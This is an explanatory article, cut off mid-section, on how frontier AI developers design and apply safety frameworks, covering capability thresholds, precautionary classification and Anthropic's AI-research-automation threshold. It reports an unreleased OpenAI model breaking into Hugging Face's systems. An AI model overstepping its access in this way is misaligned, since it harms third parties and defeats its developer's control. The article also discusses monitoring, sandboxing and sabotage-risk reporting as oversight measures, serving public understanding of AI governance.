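# How frontier AI companies build, run and justify their own safety frameworks

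## Why AI companies write their own safety rules, and what the rules contain

A frontier AI safety framework is a document that sets out how a frontier developer will look for severe dangers in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The dangers include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and seven other companies followed. Most of these companies wrote their rules before any law required it, and they still largely decide for themselves what the rules mean in practice and whether they have followed them.

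### How a frontier model comes into use

The rules apply at particular stages of making and using a model, the first of which is pretraining. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In pretraining, a cluster of computers adjusts the weights over weeks or months until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across a huge collection of writing and code. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions badly.

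Developers then refine the model in a phase called post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to teach models to write working software and to refuse dangerous requests. Gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. A model that tests as harmless after pretraining may therefore no longer do so three months later.

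A company's own staff usually use a model before the public does, which is called internal deployment. The company then releases the model, either through an app or programming interface that it runs or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. It can patch or withdraw a model that it hosts, but it cannot recall weights once they are published.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI does not yet rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to do what its developers intend). It relies instead on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. This approach is partly a response to an accident in July 2026, when an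 unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rules that applied only at release would not have covered this incident, which led OpenAI to conclude that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

### The parts of a framework, and one model's path through them

A full framework has six parts: the harms it covers, the capability thresholds that trigger action, the tests for those thresholds, the safeguards that must follow, the people who decide, and what the company publishes. The example here takes an imaginary model, Heron, through all six, following Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic has since replaced that version of its framework (RSP for short), but it laid out the sequence unusually clearly.

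Heron's developer chooses which harms its framework will cover before Heron exists. Frameworks cover extreme harms and leave fraud or abuse to ordinary usage policies. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's graded comparison of AI companies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds five criteria for tracking a capability: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. On that basis, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and handles persuasion through other policies. Suppose Heron's developer tracks only weapons.

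Next it needs a capability threshold, a description of the level of ability at which the company must reassess the model or strengthen its protections. It borrows one of Anthropic's, which is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

As Heron nears completion, testing starts. Anthropic's policy began with a quick check on whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo full tests. This required either a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power spent on training adjusted for better methods, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Heron meets the fourfold threshold, so the full tests go ahead. Volunteers with some knowledge of biology work through a planning exercise,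 half with Heron and half with only a search engine. The Heron group does clearly better but still makes mistakes that would probably make a real attempt fail.

The testers can't tell whether Heron has crossed the threshold. In this situation, Anthropic's policy required the company to act as if a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Heron's developer follows the same rule.

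That brings in the safeguards, which come in two kinds. Some limit misuse. In plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy versions, the company described four layers:

- controls on who gets what kind of access;
- classifiers, which are models that screen questions and answers as they pass;
- slower monitoring after the fact;
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, the tricks that get round a model's refusals.

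Developers stack these safeguards because each one will sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring for the same reason. Other safeguards protect the weights from theft, since a thief with the weights can run the model without the company's filters. Heron's developer must then test the safeguards by having people try persistently to get the dangerous help from Heron, and must check that Heron has not reached the next threshold.

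In this company, the chief executive and a safety officer now decide whether to release Heron with its new protections or hold it until the protections work. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Heron's chief executive and safety officer choose to release it, and the company publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards but omits details that would help someone make a weapon. After six months of further improvements, the company will test Heron again.

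Linking thresholds to specific safeguards is the most important part of a safety framework, but a company can leave it out. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical thresholds and mentioned filters and safety training in general terms, but did not explain how a breach would trigger or change those measures. Under such a framework, a developer could learn that its model had crossed a threshold without having committed to any specific response.

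### From one company's policy to a dozen

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 19 September 2023. The company credits the underlying idea to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic meant the document to be an operating procedure for staff and a public statement of intent, and hoped that other companies would copy it and that regulators might learn from it. Being copied mattered because a company that adopts demanding precautions alone gives an advantage to rivals that don't.

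Governments were also pressing companies to make safety commitments. The White House obtained voluntary ones from leading AI companies in July 2023, and the UK government argued in a policy paper that publishing safety policies would let outsiders see how companies put their commitments into practice and would help good methods spread. The first edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, labelled "beta", is dated 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework before governments and companies met for the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

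Three companies had published safety frameworks before the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), under which each would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

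The text contains eight numbered commitments. Under the first five, companies:

1. assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how they chose them;
3. describe the mitigations that will keep risks within those thresholds;
4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold;
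5. keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

In the fourth commitment, the strongest in the document, companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The sixth covers internal accountability, with assigned roles and enough resources. In the last two, companies agree to publish how they are carrying out the rest and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks.

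The text leaves the company in charge on nearly every point. Home governments have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate", and companies explain how outsiders are involved "if at all". Companies may withhold sensitive commercial information when the harm of disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit for society. They may also change their approach if they say so publicly and give reasons. The exception is a requirement that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, though the text does not specify who should be able to do so.

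*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026, making twelve in total. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counts twelve. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The Future of Life Institute reviewed evidence up to 3 June 2026 and found no published framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral or Z.ai, although Z.ai had signed at Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu.

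At that date the five developers that matter most here had these versions in force:

| Company | Framework | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.3, 26 May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, 7 April 2026 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 |

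OpenAI's entry is the least settled. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

### How far behind the law was

The comparison uses two laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives separate dates for when those rules began to apply and when the European Commission could start enforcing them. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, and Anthropic describes it as the first American law to set safety and transparency requirements of this kind. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) gives its starting date.

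| Date | Company rules | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first RSP | |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework | |
| By 21 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework | |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | |
| 2 August 2025 | | EU rules for general-purpose models apply |
| 1 January 2026 | | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | | EU enforcement powers begin |

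The first legal rules came a little over 22 months after the first framework, and European regulators could not enforce theirs until almost three years after it.

The delay affected the content of the laws. Williams and Freund describe the company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, finds that the most demanding US state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This pattern fits both a generous reading, that legislators adopted methods companies had already shown to be workable, and a less generous one, that companies set the upper limit of their own regulation. Either way, a developer that writes its rules early has some chance of drafting the law that later binds it, which is a reason to write them apart from safety.

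Legal duties have also led some companies to write separate compliance documents. Anthropic now keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the same purpose. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### Self-regulation and its central difficulty

Self-regulation means that the firms in an industry set and enforce the rules for their own conduct without the state compelling them to. There is a decent case for it in frontier AI, because the developer sees a new model's abilities before anyone else and can revise a policy faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Anthropic, for example, put eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect in under three years.

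The problem is that the same company writes the rules, judges whether it has followed them, and bears the burden of following them. In a small example from October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may well be right, and a company acting in bad faith would be unlikely to have volunteered the lapses. But Anthropic assessed the harm from its own lapses and extended its own deadline without needing any outsider's agreement.

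Financial incentives make it harder for companies to judge their own models. Under older versions of the RSP, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have had to adopt very expensive protections or even stop, which gave it a motive not to reach that finding. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic gave this as a reason for changing the policy. They are broadly sympathetic to the new version but still conclude that the company will "effectively be grading its own homework", because independent review of its risk reports is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

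Competition makes it harder for a company to set strict rules. If one developer holds a model back for six months and its rivals do not, the public may face much the same danger from a rival's model, while the cautious company loses customers and falls behind the frontier. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its implied promise to pause on its own if it could not keep the risks acceptable.

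## Choosing the harms and capability thresholds that trigger action

Competition influences a safety framework mainly through its capability thresholds, since a company that sets them high can delay spending on safeguards but may discover too late that it needed them. To set a threshold, a company names a harm, describes how a model could cause it, turns that description into something testable, chooses tests with a margin for error, and decides in advance what it will do if the results are inconclusive.

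### From a harm to a threshold

Most frameworks start with biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Several add the automation of AI research, which does no direct harm but could speed up AI development. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that if models do much of the work of building their successors, each new model arrives sooner, which leaves less time to check it before it starts helping to build the next. This loop is called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

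The company then needs a threat model, which describes who would do the damage, what stops them today and what the AI model would supply. For weapons, the attacker might be a science graduate who lacks the practical knowledge to make a known pathogen, or a state laboratory that has this knowledge but would gain from help designing something new. Testing whether a model can coach the graduate reveals little about its value to the laboratory, so the two attackers need separate thresholds. Anthropic added a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

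Every way of turning a threat model into a measurement has a drawback. A threshold based on an ability, such as giving a novice significant help, stays close to the harm, but no company can run the real experiment, so testers use substitutes such as written planning exercises. A threshold based on a result, such as the speed of research, is easier to measure, but only after the result has happened. Behaviour, such as how often a model answers forbidden questions, is the easiest to measure, but a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and a jailbreak may extract it.

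The tests also need a safety margin, because testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability and because the model may improve before they test it again. Anthropic's first RSP included a sixfold buffer, meaning the tests were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because abilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale. That is less reassuring now that so much improvement comes from post-training.

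OpenAI made a worse misjudgement in July 2026. Its monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models. That trigger is not based on a threat model, but staff can apply it without first working out exactly how dangerous a new model is.

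### How five companies' thresholds compare

The table summarizes the main thresholds. The Google DeepMind and Meta rows use the 2025 editions of their frameworks, which both companies updated in April 2026, so these rows may not match the current wording.

| Company and edition | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | AI research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP version 3 series (2026) | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make known weapons. CB-2: significant help with novel weapons | No formal threshold in version 3.0 | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or overall progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly owing in substantial part to AI |
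| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: meaningful help for novices to create known threats. Critical: enabling experts to create highly dangerous new ones, or carrying out the whole process without a human | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: doing this without a human against many hardened critical systems | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated AI research, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
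| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Progress at about twice the 2020–2024 rate, or full automation of any Google AI research team at comparable cost |
| Meta, version 1.1 (2025) | High: significant help towards a listed scenario. Critical: uniquely enabling it | The same two levels, for scenarios such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company | None |
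| xAI (August 2025) | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | The same limit on restricted queries | None; a separate limit on how often the model lies in a test |

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology describe almost the same attacker, so a model that reaches one should usually reach the other. The companies' thresholds for research automation differ much more. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set the rate at a doubling of progress, so that two years of earlier progress take 12 months. OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up, or two years of progress in under five months. Two companies could therefore have the same speed-up while only one had crossed its highest threshold.

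Thresholds also differ in what they compare a model against. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays fixed as AI improves. Meta's threshold covers only models that "uniquely" enable an attack, so a model no longer meets it once a rival has released one that enables the same attack. This is partly reasonable, because holding back a model does little good if everyone can use an equivalent. But if every company reasoned this way, each release would loosen the rules for the next.

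### When the tests give no clear answer

Like Heron's developer, OpenAI has dealt with unclear results by treating the model as having crossed the threshold, a practice known as precautionary classification. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and operates other software for its user. In February 2026 OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity.

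GPT-6 Astra raised the same doubt at the next level, Critical. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before release at High. At Critical it also calls for them during development, where they begin to slow the company's own research. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin reports that by 18 August it had concluded that Astra may have reached that level, which was one reason it rewrote the framework. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level and limited access to the model's full cyber abilities.

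The main argument for precaution is that proving a model lacks an ability can take months of expert work, and people are exposed during that time if the company wrongly assumes the model lacks it. But a precautionary label also gives outsiders less information. Someone who learns that OpenAI treats a model as High cannot tell whether the model has the ability or the testers ran out of questions hard enough to rule it out. The company also decides how much doubt justifies the label, and it will find precaution easier when the matching safeguards already exist and cost little.

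Anthropic took extra precautions without changing a model's classification. Under the policy in force by early 2026, once a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Because of this difficulty, it had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The company therefore did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, which made the disputed judgement less important.

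A model can also reach one threshold in a domain but not another. In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. If Anthropic was wrong about CB-1, some legitimate biologists face unnecessary filters. If it was wrong about CB-2, a capable team may be getting help with a new kind of weapon while the company believes that the model cannot provide it. The CB-2 finding is also harder to support, because experts have to judge whether a model's advice would work for a weapon that nobody has made.

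### A worked example: Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI research automation several times, and its models have come close enough to it for the wording to matter. In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling. Version 3.0 of the RSP, from February 2026, replaced these with a test of whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

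Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement in capabilities.

That clarification made the threshold much harder to reach. Cotra (2026) works through the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen METR's confidential findings. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because they find better methods. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. Doubling that to four without adding computing power any faster would require three units from better methods, three times as many as before. On other reasonable assumptions the multiple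 is nearer 2.5, and Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which the two inputs matter about equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experimental computing power)

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. So AI would have to multiply researchers' effective labour by about four to nine to double overall progress. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the multiplier needed today is about ten, though this is very uncertain. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff using its best internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times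 as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, but if the threshold had been a doubling of productivity, the reported gain would have been well past it.

Anthropic revised the threshold again in a version that took effect in July 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out its terms. Anthropic can meet the threshold with a single model able to stand in for all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Or it can meet it through the pace of improvement across models, under these conditions:

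- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline rate;
- automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power;
- continuing the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Anthropic compares its pace of progress with a two-part baseline: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help.

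#### From "not yet" to 1.9

In an outside review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company was below the threshold for automated research. METR criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. It also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

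In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident in this judgement than before, because models had begun to score too well on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further gains. In September, with Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's estimate at the time was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

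In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR's reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an "early warning threshold". These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Zinner reports that METR also calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the August report, whereas the public version said only "less than a factor of 2". Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

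The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the following months. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on one scale. The Indian Express quotes the report as saying that, since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Dividing 24 months by the multiple gives the time that two years of progress at the earlier rate would take at the new one.

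| Multiple of the earlier rate | Months for two years of earlier progress |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (low end of METR's interval) | 16.0 |
| 1.9 (METR's central estimate) | 12.6 |
| 1.97 (METR's reading of the private August report) | 12.2 |
| 2.0 (the threshold) | 12.0 |
| 2.8 (high end of METR's interval) | 8.6 |

The central estimate misses the threshold by less than three weeks, and the interval extends well to either side of the threshold, so the measurement alone can't show whether Anthropic crossed it. METR also considered interviews and other evidence, and judged that progress was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

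METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess for AI's share is about 80%. Outsiders cannot check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They would also struggle to see the acceleration for themselves, because the estimate draws on models that Anthropic has not released, and thezvi concedes that one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and the rate otherwise stayed the same.

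#### Why the baseline period matters

A multiple of 1.9 depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. METR's main comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. If the average rate in that period is set to 1, the latest year's rate is 1.9. Anthropic then meets a doubling test if its baseline rate is 0.95 or lower, which is at least 5% slower than METR's average. If instead Anthropic's fastest sustained stretch without much help from AI ran at 1.2, the latest year's rate is only about 1.6 times the baseline, and two years of baseline progress take a little over 15 months.

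METR's own wording gives a slightly different result. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as finding that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025. That is a factor of two, although METR may have been rounding. The German text of METR's report, published by uncutnews as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also lists reasons why the estimate could be too high. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated real-world effects.

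The original baseline of 2018–2024 would have been even harder to use. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it had no models of its own from the first three years and would have had to compare its recent progress with that of other developers.

The July version solves that problem, but it requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up from 1 to 1.9, and the causes add together, Anthropic would have reached about 1.18 without it. Its actual pace would then be about 1.6 times that rate, clearly short of a doubling. In its August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up. If that faster period lasted long enough to count as extended progress without AI, it also raises the baseline for judging later progress.

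Cotra concludes from the policy and METR's public findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That conclusion is reasonable if METR's comparison period can substitute for the policy's baseline. But the policy's two comparisons are stricter than METR's, and the evidence that would show how much stricter is not public.

#### Anthropic's own determination

On 5 November Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the same statement, published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would report within weeks on where it stood against its policy. Anthropic announced a decision sooner, in the paperwork for its stock market listing. It had warned investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said in a further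 amendment, quoted by Zinner, that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

The determination depends on the word "expect" in the July version. Anthropic based it on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said that observations of current models were not the basis. This is how the company could say in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before the determination, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) dates the model's release to 9 November.

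Letting expectations count makes sense for this harm. The research behind a faster trend is months old by the time the trend shows up in test scores, and Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had in the past recognised an acceleration only afterwards. If the threshold required proof, companies would keep recognising accelerations late. But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and it redacted forecasts for future models from METR's report. The flexibility that let Anthropic declare the threshold met early would also let a less careful company delay that decision by forecasting slower progress.

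Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond by recording all critical AI development activity, using AI to search those records for threats from people and models, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. In the 10 November filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

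## Deciding how binding the commitments are

Anthropic could still be weighing the implications in November 2026 because it had rewritten its policy that February. The old policy would have required it, at a minimum, to protect a model that could dramatically speed up AI research against theft by hostile states before training or releasing it. Under the current policy, if Anthropic finds that a model has this ability, it must follow a programme of monitoring, testing and reporting, but it has to hold models back only in certain competitive situations.

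A company writing a safety framework has to choose how much discretion to keep. It can promise not to train or release a model past a threshold without specified safeguards, as Anthropic did in versions 1.0 to 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Or it can publish goals and regular risk reports but keep discretion over how to act on them, as Anthropic has done since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets the threshold that the company declared met in November.

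### The promise in versions 1.0 to 2.2

The older versions paired each threshold with an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of safeguards that a model past the threshold had to have. ASL-3 required protection against persistent misuse and against theft by criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers. ASL-4 would have added protection against states, but Anthropic never clearly defined it.

In version 2.2, Anthropic set out what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready:

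1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a subject or passing those questions to a weaker model.
2. If temporary measures fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model and put a less capable one in its place. If the weakness was in security, it would delete the weights.
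3. Until its security met the standard, Anthropic would not train any other model as capable as this one, and would pause training if a model reached that level.

Anthropic expected to withdraw models or delete weights only rarely. The ban on further training depended only on security, so the company could keep training before its misuse filters were finished.

This promise was never absolute. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose financially disinterested trustees can elect most of the directors, and nobody outside the company had to agree. A footnote also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund trace this exception back to version 1.0, where it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.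 Version 2.0 widened it to any developer whose weaker safeguards posed a serious risk to the world, so by 2026 the promise was already much weaker than the one Anthropic had made in 2023.

### How version 3 works

Version 3 begins with a table that separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do. The two are nearly the same at the lowest weapons threshold, where a model could help a science graduate make a known weapon. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for such models, and it expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry.

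The gap is wider for novel weapons, where Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for resisting theft by states. Its own plan is to apply ASL-3-grade protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on detecting such threats. For automated AI research, it recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing a model. Its own plan consists of the monitoring and alignment tests described above, ambitious security projects, better internal red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break its own safeguards), and reports reviewed by at least one outsider.

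Anthropic advises the industry to make "a strong argument" at every threshold that the danger is contained. It stopped specifying safeguards for future models because it found fixed lists "overly rigid". It accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and would like outside bodies to judge the arguments. Until such bodies exist, each company judges its own argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company can always convince itself that the danger is contained if the release matters enough to it.

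The next part is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which the company will grade itself openly. Anthropic says it will try not to make goals easier simply because it can't reach them. Many of the goals require several departments to cooperate, sometimes against commercial priorities, and Anthropic hopes that publishing dates will push them to cooperate.

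Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, setting out its case for how much risk its current models pose. Several models may come out between reports, so Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board and the LTBT must also approve a report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that rivals' models pose anyway.

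The remaining part, Appendix A, contains the promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are those past the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
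- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their precautions.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

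None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay a model because of a weapons threshold. It is also unclear whether the November determination, which did not rest on any current model, triggers the first two. The appendix applies only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has none unless it concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold or soon will.

Readers could take Appendix A of version 3.0 for a complete list of the cases in which Anthropic would pause. In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic clarified that it remains "free to take measures such as pausing" whenever it thinks them appropriate, and said that this had always been true. The current text adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Staff who want a pause can cite this language, but it does not oblige the company to do anything, since any company is free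 to stop its own work. Version 2.2 also required procedures and exercises for pausing training. Version 3 does not, and thezvi worries that Anthropic may be unprepared to pause even if it wants to.

### Letting rivals' conduct change the rules

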